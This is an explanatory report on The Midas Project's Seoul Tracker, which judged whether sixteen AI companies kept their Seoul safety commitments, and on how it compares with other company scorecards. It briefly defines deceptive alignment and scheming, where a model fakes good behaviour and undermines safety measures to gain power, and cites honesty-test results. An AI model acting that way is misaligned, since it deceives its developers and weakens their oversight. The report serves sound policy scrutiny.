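# The Midas Project's Seoul Tracker: its reception and how it compares with other scorecards of AI companies

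## What the Seoul Tracker measured and what it found

The Seoul Tracker is a web report card on sixteen AI companies. The Midas Project, a small American watchdog nonprofit, launched it in February 2025 to check whether those companies had kept the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, usually called the Seoul commitments, which they made to governments at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024. Each company had promised to publish a safety framework, which is a policy on how it assesses severe risks from its most capable models, what level of risk it would refuse to accept, and what it would do if the risk reached that level.

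### What the companies promised

The British and South Korean governments announced the pledge on 21 May 2024. Nine of the sixteen original signatories were American: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. The others were Cohere from Canada, Mistral AI from France, Naver and Samsung Electronics from South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, and Zhipu.ai from China. MLex (2025) reported that Nvidia, Magic, and the Chinese companies MiniMax and 01.ai joined on 7 February 2025, a few days before the deadline. The tracker covers only the original sixteen.

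The pledge concerns "frontier" AI alone, meaning general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones in existence. The full text, available in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an entry in an online archive of AI laws and policies, runs to eight numbered paragraphs after a preamble. Someone checking up on a company will mostly care about these promises:

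1. Assess the risks of a frontier model before deploying it and, "as appropriate", before and during training. The assessment should cover what the model can do, where people will use it, and how well the safeguards work.
2. Set risk thresholds, the levels at which a severe risk becomes intolerable unless the company reduces it, and monitor how close each model comes to them. The company should explain how it chose the thresholds and give specific examples of situations that would cross them.
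3. Say what happens when a model reaches a threshold, and how the company will choose and apply safeguards to keep risks below it.
4. Hold the model back, neither developing nor deploying it, if no safeguard can keep the risk below the threshold.
5. Publish a framework covering all of this by the next summit, which opened in Paris on 10 February 2025.

The UK government made the fourth promise a headline point of its announcement, and it is the one that could cost a company a lot of money. But the company itself judges whether the remaining risk is low enough to continue, and the text provides for no inspector or penalty. In Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*, Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern deep learning, welcomed the promise to halt dangerous models and said that regulation would have to accompany a voluntary pledge. In the same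 article, Beth Barnes, the founder of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, called for international agreement on "red lines", a phrase The Midas Project later used for what the companies had promised to draw up.

The remaining paragraphs are less strict. Companies promised to assign staff and resources to the work, to be open about how they carry it out, and to explain how, if at all, outsiders help check it. They may withhold details that would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets to a degree out of proportion to the public benefit. They may also change their approach as the science develops, if they announce and explain the change. The definitions at the end state, "It should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached."

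### How the tracker worked

Tyler Johnston founded The Midas Project in early 2024 and is its director. He had worked at The Humane League and the Good Food Institute, and he wanted to bring the animal movement's corporate pressure campaigns to AI. When the organization appealed for donations in late 2024, he was still its only full-time employee.

Johnston put the tracker online on the first official day of the Paris summit, which was the deadline for the companies' promise. Unlike existing scorecards of AI companies, it was used to check whether companies had kept a promise of their own by a set date.

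Each company received a verdict on whether it met the pledge (fulfilled, partial or unfulfilled) and a separate letter grade from A to F for quality. A company could therefore publish a framework with every required part, earn the verdict "fulfilled", and still get a mediocre grade because the parts were weak. Johnston described the grades as an opinionated view of the commitments as written and, where he had evidence, as carried out, and he asked readers not to take them too seriously.

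The Midas Project says the tracker "assesses progress across the five key components" to reach the verdict, but its short description of the tracker does not list them. The most likely candidates are the first five paragraphs of the pledge, which cover risk assessment, thresholds, safeguards, the procedure at a threshold (including holding a model back), and continued investment in improving all four.

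### The results

The tracker found that six companies had met the commitments in full, four had met them in part, and six had fallen short, according to *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) from ITU, the United Nations telecommunications agency. These numbers are consistent with The Midas Project's press release (2025), which announced that ten of the sixteen companies had not publicly fulfilled every component. Anthropic received the highest grade, a B-, and six companies received an F.

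The press release named three of the ten companies that fell short: Meta, xAI and Mistral AI. Most of the others can be inferred from a list of existing frameworks that METR (2025) compiled in March. It included twelve frameworks, ten from original signatories and two from the late joiners Nvidia and Magic. That leaves six original signatories, including Mistral, with no framework. These are almost certainly the six companies rated "unfulfilled", because a company that had published nothing could hardly have met a promise to publish, even in part. Meta and xAI had published something but still fell short, which puts them under "partial".

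| Original signatories | Framework by March 2025 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Samsung Electronics, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu.ai | None | Unfulfilled |
| Meta, xAI | Yes (xAI's was a draft) | Partial |
| Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI | Yes | Six fulfilled, two partial |

Nothing beyond the last row can be inferred with certainty. Anthropic is very probably one of the six, since it got the best grade. Two of the other seven missed some component, but the announced totals do not show which two. Readers who need the verdict on a particular company, such as Amazon or Cohere, can find it on the tracker. Having a framework does not mean that a company passed.

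The first row is more certain, and later counts support it. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (November 2025) found that eight of the twenty signatories had no framework, including all three Chinese ones. The six in the table plus MiniMax and 01.ai make eight. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (December 2025), a later edition of the same survey, still included the same twelve companies. The six companies in the table probably also received the six Fs, though The Midas Project did not say so in its press release.

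The Midas Project found that the risk thresholds in all the existing frameworks were vague and left risks out. It also praised many of the frameworks, including those of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, for addressing dangers that safety researchers had warned about, such as help with biological weapons and cyberattacks, models acting on their own, and deceptive alignment, in which a model appears to share its developers' aims while pursuing others.

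The complaint about vague thresholds seems inconsistent with the six full passes. The signatories had agreed that it should be possible to tell whether a model has crossed a threshold, and a vague threshold makes that hard. A strict reader could have failed all sixteen companies on this commitment alone. The Midas Project evidently accepted vague thresholds when deciding its verdicts and lowered companies' grades for them instead. A "fulfilled" verdict therefore means that a company published the required parts, but not that an outsider could use them to tell whether the company had broken its commitments.

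### Two companies, from pledge to verdict

Anthropic already had a framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, when it signed in Seoul, so it had no difficulty meeting the deadline. On risk assessment, Anthropic describes regular evaluations that look for warning signs of catastrophic risk, threat models developed with external experts, and red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model do harm. Gallagher explained in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, published in The Midas Project's newsletter, that the policy's core at the time was a set of if-then rules. If a model reached a given capability, Anthropic would put a given safeguard in place or else pause. These rules include the threshold, the procedure for when a model reaches it, and the promise to hold a model back, so "fulfilled" is the natural verdict.

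The most likely reason Anthropic received only a B- is that The Midas Project's criticism of thresholds applied to every company, including Anthropic. The verdict is also out of date on the most important promise, because a year later, in February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause development when it could not meet its own safety thresholds.

xAI had much less to show. It published an eight-page draft at the time of the Paris summit, and Gallagher describes the draft as largely placeholders. There was a document, then, but not a finished framework, and The Midas Project counted xAI among the ten that fell short. By mid-May the company had also missed its own deadline for a final version, as Wiggers (2025), in *xAI’s promised safety report is MIA*, reported. A fuller one appeared in August 2025.

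That August version set a numerical threshold, which most frameworks lacked. xAI would not deploy a model that lied more than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty. One week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, a coding model that lied 71.9% of the time on the test. xAI said the threshold did not apply to a model designed for coding. Gallagher objects that the danger of losing control of a model is, if anything, greater when it acts as an agent, as coding models do. Because the threshold was a number, outsiders could compare the model's result with it and see that the release was open to dispute.

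### The escape clauses in Meta's and Google's frameworks

Johnston also worried about frameworks that companies published on time, because Meta's and Google's both included wording that seemed to let the companies out of their own promises.

Meta promised to restrict access to a small number of experts and to protect the model against hacking and theft, but only "insofar as is technically feasible and commercially practicable". Johnston thought the last two words made the promise meaningless, and pointed out that with such a condition one could safely offer a million dollars to anybody who asked. In his view, Meta would protect the model only when doing so suited its interests, as a company would without any promise.

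Google's clause depends on what its rivals do. The company argued that some safeguards do society much less good unless every developer of comparable models adopts them. It therefore presented these safeguards as recommendations to the whole industry, and wrote that its own adoption of the framework's protocols "may depend on whether such organizations across the field adopt similar protocols".

Both companies' positions have some merit. No firm can promise unlimited spending on security, and Meta's proviso qualifies only one safeguard in its framework. Google's reasoning makes economic sense, because the public gains little from one company guarding its model closely if thieves can take an equally capable one from a competitor.

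Neither point excuses a company from the pledge, though. Johnston asked, somewhat sarcastically, whether he had missed a passage in the Seoul commitments that allowed companies to abandon them when others were doing worse or when commercial interest required it. The text contains no such passage. Its only commercial exception covers what a company must disclose, and no paragraph makes one signatory's duties depend on another's conduct. If adequate protection proves too expensive, the fourth promise requires the company to hold the model back. A company that finds its framework unworkable may revise it, but it must do so publicly and give reasons. An escape clause written in advance lets the company leave out a safeguard without a public explanation, so outsiders may never learn that it made a choice.

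Johnston concluded by asking whether policies with such disclaimers fulfil a commitment at all or are statements of intent. He compared them to the safeguards that Anthropic had said it expected to adopt for more capable models but had not committed to. He did not object to statements of intent, and thought that publishing them was useful and might help lawmakers later, but he wanted companies to label them as such.

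The label matters more once the law relies on these documents. New legislation was starting to build frameworks into its reporting requirements when Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) examined twelve of them for SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates companies' risk management. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* uses 65 weighted criteria to assess what each framework commits the company to do. An escape clause makes that commitment hard to determine. Meta's security promise extends only to what is commercially practicable, so a regulator who wanted to enforce it would first have to establish what was practicable for Meta, and Meta holds most of the evidence.

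## How the tracker was received and whether it changed anything

The Seoul Tracker found an audience among people who already followed AI safety, and one United Nations agency used its results. The press almost ignored it. There is little sign that the tracker changed what companies did. The six companies that had no framework in February 2025 still had none that December. xAI did replace its draft with a full framework six months after the tracker appeared, but the company was also under pressure from several other sources.

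### The AI safety community

Johnston announced the tracker in a short post on 10 February 2025 and invited feedback. He concluded that compliance and quality were both much worse than he had hoped. He saw little urgency or rigour, although supporters of voluntary frameworks had predicted that companies would try to outdo each other on safety to win talented staff and public trust. He also thought the policies differed mostly in how vague they were, which gives lawmakers little to choose from. Supporters had said that companies would try different practices and lawmakers could later adopt the best.

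Stelling and colleagues later published evidence for both complaints. They found the commitments in twelve frameworks so vague that it was hard to predict a company's decisions or tell whether it had complied. They also calculated that a company that adopted every leading practice its peers already used would score 54% on their criteria, triple the median. Since those practices were public, companies competing on safety would presumably have copied more of them.

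Johnston hoped the tracker would show outsiders that some voluntary frameworks deserve more trust than others, but most of the people who mentioned it were insiders. One person who listed groups monitoring AI companies called it the most relevant of The Midas Project's several websites. Another, who was preparing a grant application and looking for sites that follow the safety of leading developers, had found only the tracker and AI Lab Watch, where Zach Stein-Perlman rates companies' safety practices. Both described what the tracker covers but did not discuss its grades. Public argument about particular grades, which would have tested Johnston's judgement, is hard to find.

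### The press

The Midas Project issued its press release on 19 February through EIN Presswire, a service that distributes announcements and accepts no responsibility for their accuracy. The website Journal of Cyber Policy reprinted it, and a blog carried The Midas Project's text the next day. These copies can look like news coverage in search results, but no journalist had checked the findings or asked the companies for a reply. No independent article about the launch has been found.

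The independent reporting that did follow was about xAI. When the company missed its 10 May deadline for a final version of its draft framework, Wiggers credited The Midas Project in the TechCrunch story. On 14 May, *xAI misses its own AI safety deadline so what now* (Çelebi, 2025) covered the same story for the technology site Dataconomy. Çelebi noted that the draft applied only to unspecified future models "not currently in development" and did not explain how xAI would choose and apply safeguards.

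Çelebi also credited The Midas Project with the news, but did not mention the tracker. The article instead cited SaferAI's judgement that xAI's risk management was "very weak". It placed the Seoul summit in February 2025, apparently confusing it with the one in Paris. The Midas Project had become a useful source on whether companies had met their deadlines, but its grades went unused. That may be because reporters can confirm a missed deadline in minutes but would have to explain a letter grade, which is an opinion.

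Other scorecards have attracted more interest. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) covered the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a twice-yearly report in which invited experts grade leading AI companies, and treated the grades and rankings as news in themselves. The Future of Life Institute has well-known professors on its panel, and each new edition gives journalists a new reason to write about it. The Midas Project had hardly any staff, and the deadline that made its tracker newsworthy came only once.

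### Official bodies and researchers

The tracker's most prominent user was ITU, which repeated its totals for the three verdicts to a wider audience without adding a check of its own. The tracker was ITU's only source in that passage for how companies had performed, and ITU concluded that their engagement was "uneven". ITU left out the letter grades, which was sensible given Johnston's own caution about them. But it described the tracker only as a civil society project, and its footnote gives only the name "Seoul Commitment Tracker", without an author or date, so its readers would not learn that a very small advocacy group had made these judgements.

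In August 2025, British politicians complained about Google DeepMind's delayed safety report for its Gemini 2.5 Pro model, according to Fortune's *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of breach of trust* (2025). The company replied that it was fulfilling its public commitments, including those made in Seoul. The tracker was built to judge whether companies are keeping the Seoul commitments, but it would have helped the lawmakers only a little because it mainly assesses a company's policy, and they were asking about the report for a single model.

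About a year after the tracker's launch, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that outside assessments of whether companies comply with their frameworks were still limited. Gallagher cites this finding from the report, which more than 100 experts from 30 countries guided.

The clearest evidence of how researchers received the tracker comes from the Future of Life Institute, which surveys similar projects in each edition of its index. In July 2025, the *AI Safety Index* (2025) named SaferAI's ratings and two sites by Stein-Perlman as the most comprehensive. The two later editions named them again, along with some work on transparency. None of the three surveys includes the tracker, perhaps because it covers only one pledge and seemed too narrow.

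That explanation became less convincing in December 2025, when the Future of Life Institute added an indicator on the Seoul commitments themselves. In the July 2026 edition, the institute based this indicator on the UK government's text of the pledge and companies' own survey answers, and did not cite the tracker there either. The indicator covers only seven of the sixteen original signatories, so anyone who wants a verdict on one of the other nine, such as Amazon, Microsoft or Samsung, still has to use the tracker.

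### Did more companies publish frameworks?

The tracker does not seem to have shamed more companies into publishing frameworks. METR counted the same twelve in December 2025 as in March, so the six original signatories that had published nothing by the February deadline still had no framework on severe risks ten months later.

Two of the six had published something else. According to METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an online index of such documents, IBM had summarized its existing AI governance practices, and Samsung had published a safety framework for AI that runs on devices. Even if the tracker prompted these documents, neither fulfills the pledge. IBM's summary is not a framework for managing severe risks, and Samsung's framework does not cover frontier models.

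The Future of Life Institute, which collected information until 3 June 2026, found that two of the six, Mistral and Zhipu (now called Z.ai), still had no published framework. The December 2025 count is the most recent evidence for the other four (IBM, Inflection, Samsung and the Technology Innovation Institute). METR has continued to update its *Published company policies* in 2026, so readers can check there for later additions.

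The tracker's small audience probably had little to do with its failure to move Zhipu, because a larger organization, the Future of Life Institute, also failed. In the July 2025 edition of its scorecard, the institute told Zhipu to publish the framework it had promised in Seoul. Zhipu did engage with its critics. It answered the institute's survey for that edition and the next two, and its chief executive signed a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe. But eleven months after the request, the company still had no framework.

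The Future of Life Institute suggests that Chinese companies have less incentive to write their own rules because China already regulates AI. That cannot explain the case of Mistral, which is French. Mistral even signed the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which, as Gallagher points out, requires signatories to have a safety framework and follow it.

The tracker also went online on the day of the deadline, too late to influence who met it. Johnston remarked that Meta's and Google's documents had come out that same week, apparently to honour the pledge. The deadline itself, with governments gathering in Paris, seems to have prompted companies to publish, and most of those willing to do so had published by the time the grades appeared. A public list of laggards in the autumn of 2024 would have had a better chance of influencing companies.

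Some companies improved the frameworks they already had, which a count of documents cannot show. Meta, which The Midas Project had faulted in the tracker in 2025, later published a second version of its framework with more detail on how it identifies risks and models threats. But companies backed away from the promise that would be hardest to keep, which was to pause on their own if a model approached a red line. The Future of Life Institute found in 2026 that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped such pledges. Some made their restraint depend on what competitors do, the kind of condition Johnston had objected to in Google's framework. The Midas Project now follows such changes on a separate dashboard called Watchtower, which was Gallagher's source for the cases in the 2026 article.

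### What made xAI publish?

xAI is the best candidate for a company that the tracker influenced. On 20 August 2025 xAI (2025) published a Risk Management Framework that filled some of the draft's obvious gaps. It covered the company's existing models. Besides a threshold for honesty, it set one for dangerous knowledge: xAI would deploy a system only if it answered fewer than one in twenty restricted questions on biology and chemistry. It also listed five steps on the way to a biological or chemical weapon, such as getting around controls on supplies, at which filters should stop the model from helping.

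The size of this improvement is debatable. In METR's comparison, the framework lacks three of nine common elements: conditions for halting development, a plan for drawing out a model's full abilities during tests, and a schedule for testing. The pledge covers halting development, so a strict grader could still have rated xAI "partial". Stein-Perlman was harsher, writing in AI Lab Watch's *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* that the framework did very little to reduce risk and that its honesty test had almost nothing to do with catastrophic misalignment.

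The Midas Project can claim some credit for xAI publishing its framework at all. It drew attention to the missed deadline in May, the press repeated the criticism, and xAI published the framework three months later. But the pressure was over a deadline xAI had set for itself, and the tracker's verdict and grade had no visible effect.

Others were also pressing xAI by then, and their demands fit the timing better. In July, the Future of Life Institute told the company to bring its draft up to the level of Anthropic's and OpenAI's frameworks. The same month, Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*, criticized xAI for releasing its newest model without a system card, the document in which developers usually report a model's safety tests. In August, xAI published its framework along with its first model card, a document of the same kind. The pledge had not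 specifically required a model card, which suggests that the criticism over Grok 4 was at least part of the reason xAI acted.

The law may have mattered even more. The European Union's obligations for providers of general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, the same month xAI published its framework, and xAI signed the safety and security chapter of the accompanying code. xAI's later revisions follow legal dates and wording even more closely. It issued a successor on 31 December 2025, the day before California's Senate Bill 53 took effect, and titled it "Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework". The California law requires large developers to publish a "frontier AI framework". In the next version, dated 30 June, xAI (2026) adopted terms from the European code. The Future of Life Institute also links the fuller frameworks from xAI and four other companies to approaching deadlines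 in the United States and Europe.

European law and the criticism of Grok 4 are each more likely than the tracker to have been the main cause of the August version. California's law, signed only in September, cannot explain that version. The Midas Project's complaint in May may have added to the pressure, but only people inside xAI would know how much.

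## How four other efforts judge AI companies

The Midas Project judged companies against a promise they had made themselves. Three of the other four efforts use different standards. Zach Stein-Perlman of AI Lab Watch wrote his own list of what companies should do, SaferAI borrowed its standard from older dangerous industries, and the Future of Life Institute relies on a panel of experts. The fourth, METR, describes companies' policies without scoring them.

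### AI Lab Watch

Stein-Perlman launched his scorecard in 2024 without funding or an organization behind it. AI Lab Watch (2025) lists actions that would make a catastrophe from powerful AI less likely, gathers public information on what companies are doing about each, and converts that information into percentage scores. He chooses the criteria, weights and scores himself, and describes the numbers as largely judgement calls.

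He rewrote the content from scratch in May 2025. The version of 13 July covers seven companies, and the top three scored as follows:

| Category | Weight | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 27% | 44% | 29% | 32% |
| Scheming risk prevention | 21% | 3% | 8% | 2% |
| Boosting safety research | 14% | 68% | 56% | 37% |
| Misuse prevention | 12% | 12% | 4% | 5% |
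| Preparation for extreme security | 12% | 3% | 5% | 0% |
| Sharing information on risks | 8% | 35% | 13% | 32% |
| Planning | 6% | 14% | 26% | 0% |
| Weighted total | | 27% | 21% | 17% |

Meta got 5%, xAI and Microsoft 3% each, and DeepSeek 1%. Scheming means that a model fakes good behaviour and undermines safety measures to gain power. Extreme security means guarding a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, against even the world's most capable hacking organizations.

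The total is a weighted average of the category scores. Anthropic, the leading company, scored 44% for risk assessment, which adds about 12 points, and 68% for safety research, which adds nearly 10 more. Together they supply about 21 of its 27 points. Anthropic therefore earned most of its score by testing models and publishing research, and almost nothing for preparing against scheming models or theft.

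Readers complained most persistently about the percentages. Stein-Perlman (2025), in *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety*, told readers that he did not "feel great about the numbers" and saw the site mostly as a collection of information. When one reader, Zac Hatfield-Dodds, asked why it then had so many numbers, Stein-Perlman replied that they were much better than nothing and than any existing substitute, and that he knew of no good way to play them down without losing their value. Another reader called it silly to score guesswork and asked what 100% or 37% would mean, but nobody in the thread answered him. A score of 100% would presumably mean doing everything on a list that Stein-Perlman says is not exhaustive. The scores are good enough for comparing 27% with 3%, but hardly for comparing 5% with 3%.

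Another objection dates from the 2024 launch. Releasing a model's weights lets anyone download and alter it, and one reader pointed out that the deployment category in effect penalized companies for doing so, although it was far from clear that open release was harmful at the time. Stein-Perlman agreed that this part was flawed. He had meant to accept open release by a company with a good policy for deciding when a model had become too dangerous, but parts of the site required weights to stay private. He doubted that fixing this would change any company's score. The rebuilt site has no deployment category, and its misuse category covers models that companies run on their own servers.

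The same reader wanted companies to be scored on how they behave towards legislation. His organization had co-sponsored SB 1047, a California AI safety bill, and he had found some companies much more hostile to it than others. Stein-Perlman said he would link to a good account of companies' lobbying if one existed, and might defer to it. By September 2025 he had compiled one himself and concluded that every leading American developer opposed strong regulation to some degree. Lobbying is still not one of the seven scored categories, so opposing safety laws does not lower a company's score.

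Others thought Google protected its secrets better than young companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI. Stein-Perlman shared that impression but could not find objective criteria, based on public information, to capture it.

According to the Future of Life Institute, he last updated the site on 15 September 2025. Its explanations of what companies should do are still useful, but its scores describe the companies as they were more than a year ago.

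### SaferAI's ratings

SaferAI, which is based in France, measures companies' safety frameworks against risk management in aviation, nuclear power and finance. Its assessors read only the frameworks. For their first ratings, in October 2024, they also counted research papers and model cards, but this favoured companies that publish a lot, and a paper may describe something a company did only once. Anthropic and Google DeepMind both scored lower in July 2025 than in October 2024. Because the assessors were counting different evidence, the drop does not prove that the companies' risk management got worse.

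The 65 criteria fall into four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them, and governance, which covers who decides and who checks. Each criterion gets one of seven marks from 0% to 100%. A mark of 10% means the framework barely acknowledges the subject, and 50% means it covers the subject moderately well but leaves important gaps. Firm wording such as "we will" earns a higher mark than "we may consider".

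One criterion requires a company to justify leaving a known risk out of its framework. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got 10% for this, and Meta and xAI got 0%, in marks that the Future of Life Institute (2025) reproduced for its July 2025 index. Anthropic got 50% on a second criterion, which measures how well the framework covers the risks described in the literature. The two count equally, so Anthropic got 30% for known risks. Known risks make up 40% of risk identification, which makes up a quarter of the total. The criterion on exclusions is therefore worth 5% of the final score, and Anthropic's 10% added half a percentage point.

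SaferAI's later study, *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks*, shows how much judgement goes into such a mark. Cohere justified excluding nuclear and radiological risks and models that copy themselves by saying that research on them was immature and often lacked clear threat models, but it still got no more than 10%. Two researchers did the first scoring and two others reviewed it. SaferAI published its reasons for all 780 marks, with quotations from the frameworks, so readers can check why Cohere scored so low.

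| Company | Overall score |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% |
| OpenAI | 33% |
| G42 | 24% |
| Meta | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% |
| Amazon, Microsoft | 18% |
| Nvidia, xAI | 16% |
| Magic | 11% |
| Naver | 10% |
| Cohere | 8% |

The median score is 18%, a third of the 54% that a company could reach by copying its peers' best practices. The gap is widest in governance, where the median is 20% and the combined best practices would score 75%. Only Anthropic gave any detail about an executive in charge of risk, and seven of the twelve companies scored 0% on internal audit. Companies could fix these gaps by adopting practices that their peers or banks already use. Risk analysis is harder to improve, since even the combined best practices would score only 39%.

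SaferAI's benchmark is open to the objection that no young industry could match nuclear power. SaferAI concedes that low scores may be natural and calls the benchmark aspirational, but argues that regulators and investors may expect the same assurance from AI companies as from other dangerous industries. The 54% is a better defence, because it comes entirely from promises AI companies have already made.

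The objection that the ratings reward good writing is harder to answer. SaferAI admits that a careful company with a thin document could score below a careless one with a detailed document, and that a company could earn high marks for thresholds set too high to catch anything. Yet its scale describes the top mark as exemplary "implementation", so Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025) told readers that 100% meant a company had implemented its measures in an exemplary way. The scores cannot show this, because the assessors saw only what companies had written.

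SaferAI also helped write one of the frameworks it marked, G42's, which came third, ahead of those of Meta and Google DeepMind. The study discloses this in its footnotes. SaferAI may have marked the framework generously, or its advice may have produced a document that does contain more of what SaferAI looks for. Either way, G42's rank is weak evidence of how it would have done without that help, and it is best to read the published reasons before relying on it.

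SaferAI updated its ratings in July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute. The scores above predate that update and are based on Anthropic's May 2025 policy, which Anthropic replaced in February 2026.

### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's scorecard has the widest scope of the four. It assesses how responsibly companies develop and deploy AI. The fourth edition, Summer 2026, covers nine companies and uses 37 indicators in six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and accountability, and information sharing.

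Its staff gathered company documents, news reports and benchmark results, and sent the companies 35 questions about matters that are seldom public, such as protection for whistleblowers and whether outside testers have financial ties to the company. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai answered, but xAI, for the first time, did not.

Seven experts then graded the companies, each in the domains they knew best. Among them were Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook, and Yi Zeng, who heads an AI safety organization in Beijing. They gave each company one letter grade per domain, weighing the indicators as they saw fit. The institute averaged the grades within each domain, then averaged the six domain grades.

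| Company | Grade | Score (maximum 4.3) |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 |
| xAI | F | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 |

The numerical score is more informative than the letter grade because the institute appears to round down. OpenAI dropped from a C+ to a C between editions but missed a C+ by only 0.02. In existential safety, which concerns control over future systems that match or exceed human abilities, no company scored above a D+ and six failed.

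Low grades are normal for this index. Kulp (2025), in *It's 'kind of jarring'*, reported that few grades in the previous edition were above a C. Mistral was not in that edition. The institute now includes at least one company from each of North America, Europe and Asia, which is probably why it added Mistral. Mistral came last of the nine companies graded, but it is not necessarily the least safe in the industry, since many others were never graded.

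Mistral did not answer the survey and does not appear to have replied publicly to its grade. It could have objected that one indicator rewards companies for preventing users from training away a model's safeguards, which is very hard when anyone can download the model, as with many of Mistral's. Its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, attacked the wider debate in September 2026, telling CNBC that American talk of AI safety had been a cover for his rivals' "negligence" and that Mistral would not slow down (Constantin, 2026, *'A cover for the negligence'*).

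Anthropic's first place drew criticism too. Krishan (2026), in *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike*, saw a contradiction between the ranking and the panel's criticism of Anthropic's "questionable military engagements". These included a reported link to an attack on a school in Iran that killed around 120 girls. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said he did not know how the military had used its system. Military use is one of nine indicators in one of six domains, so even a grave finding there can change the overall grade only slightly. Anthropic still received a B- for current harms, the best grade among the nine companies. For readers who care mainly about military use, the evidence on it is more useful than the overall grade.

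Two of the ten indicators for information sharing also measure companies' cooperation with the institute's own projects. One is whether they answered its survey, and the other is whether they endorsed a statement against superintelligence that the institute had organized. A company could decline both for reasons unrelated to safety.

A panel accustomed to Western documents might also underrate Chinese companies, which publish fewer policies of their own, so the institute gives graders a summary of Chinese regulation for each domain. The summaries seem to have helped Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, whose ratings the institute attributes largely to that regulation and much less to their own efforts.

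The index draws partly on other scorecards. Its four indicators for safety frameworks are SaferAI's four groups of criteria, and SaferAI supplied evidence for them, although the panel assigned the grades. For safety research, the institute started from Stein-Perlman's records and added newer work. Agreement between the index and either source in those areas is therefore weaker confirmation than agreement between independent assessments would be. The institute also keeps each expert's grades confidential, so readers cannot see whether the experts broadly agreed on a C or split between B and D.

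### METR's compilation

METR indexes and compares companies' frameworks without scoring them, and it states that listing a policy is not an endorsement. It has some stake in the subject because it came up with this kind of policy in 2023.

For the December 2025 edition, METR looked for nine elements in twelve frameworks and quoted the relevant passages beside matching wording from the European code of practice and California's Senate Bill 53. All twelve include safeguards for deployment, some form of accountability and a provision for updates. Eight set conditions for halting development, and seven commit the company to drawing out a model's full abilities during tests. The frameworks from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft contain all nine elements.

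Having a full set is weak evidence of quality. SaferAI scores those same six companies between 18% and 34%. For example, METR credits xAI with capability thresholds because of a passage about thresholds that xAI "may utilize". SaferAI would mark down such wording, while METR quotes it without pointing out the "may".

METR found no capability thresholds in the frameworks of Cohere and Naver, although thresholds are central to the Seoul commitments. The two companies are therefore plausible candidates for the two "partial" verdicts that The Midas Project included in its announced totals without naming the recipients. Cohere's framework also concentrates on malware, child sexual exploitation and discrimination, whereas most of the other frameworks deal with weapons of mass destruction and large cyberattacks.

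METR's comparison is safest to use as a guide to the companies' original documents, because companies keep revising them. For example, it lists Anthropic as having conditions for halting development, based on a policy that Anthropic replaced with a weaker one two months later.

### A study of an earlier pledge

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) is the work most similar to the tracker. It covers eight promises that companies made to the White House in 2023 and 2024, on subjects such as testing, security and watermarks. The researchers split the promises into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored sixteen companies, nine of which are also on the tracker. They accepted only evidence that the companies themselves had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers scored every item separately and agreed on 75.6% of them, and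 the whole team settled the rest. OpenAI came first with 83.3%, Apple came last with 13.3%, and the average was 53.3%. Eleven companies scored zero on protecting model weights. A zero means that the researchers did not find enough public evidence, and companies had mostly not promised to publish any, so some may have kept their word in private. The Seoul commitments require publication, which makes silence much stronger evidence of failure. Positive scores can also mislead. Several companies got full marks for watermarking sound and images because they make no models that produce them. Wang and colleagues published a justification for each score, and their yes-or-no items are easier to check than the tracker's letter grades.

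### The four efforts beside the tracker

| | What it measures | Evidence | Who judges, and how | Latest results | Present state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul Tracker | Whether sixteen companies kept the Seoul commitments | Published frameworks, and conduct where known | The Midas Project; a verdict and a grade from A to F | Six fulfilled, four partial, six unfulfilled; best grade B- (Anthropic) | Results from February 2025 |
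| AI Lab Watch | How much companies do to prevent extreme risks | Public information | Zach Stein-Perlman; weighted percentages | Anthropic 27%, DeepSeek 1% (July 2025) | No updates since September 2025 |
| SaferAI's ratings | How strong a framework's commitments are | The text of twelve frameworks | SaferAI's researchers; 65 weighted criteria | Anthropic 34%, Cohere 8%, median 18% | Updated in July 2026; these scores are older |
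| AI Safety Index | How responsibly nine companies act overall | Public documents, news, benchmarks and a survey | Seven experts; averaged letter grades | Anthropic C+ (2.66), Mistral F (0.33) | New edition twice a year; latest July 2026 |
| METR's compilation | What frameworks contain | The text of twelve frameworks | METR; nine elements, no scores | Six companies have all nine | Comparison from December 2025; list of policies still updated in 2026 |

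## Why the scorecards disagree, and what they cannot show

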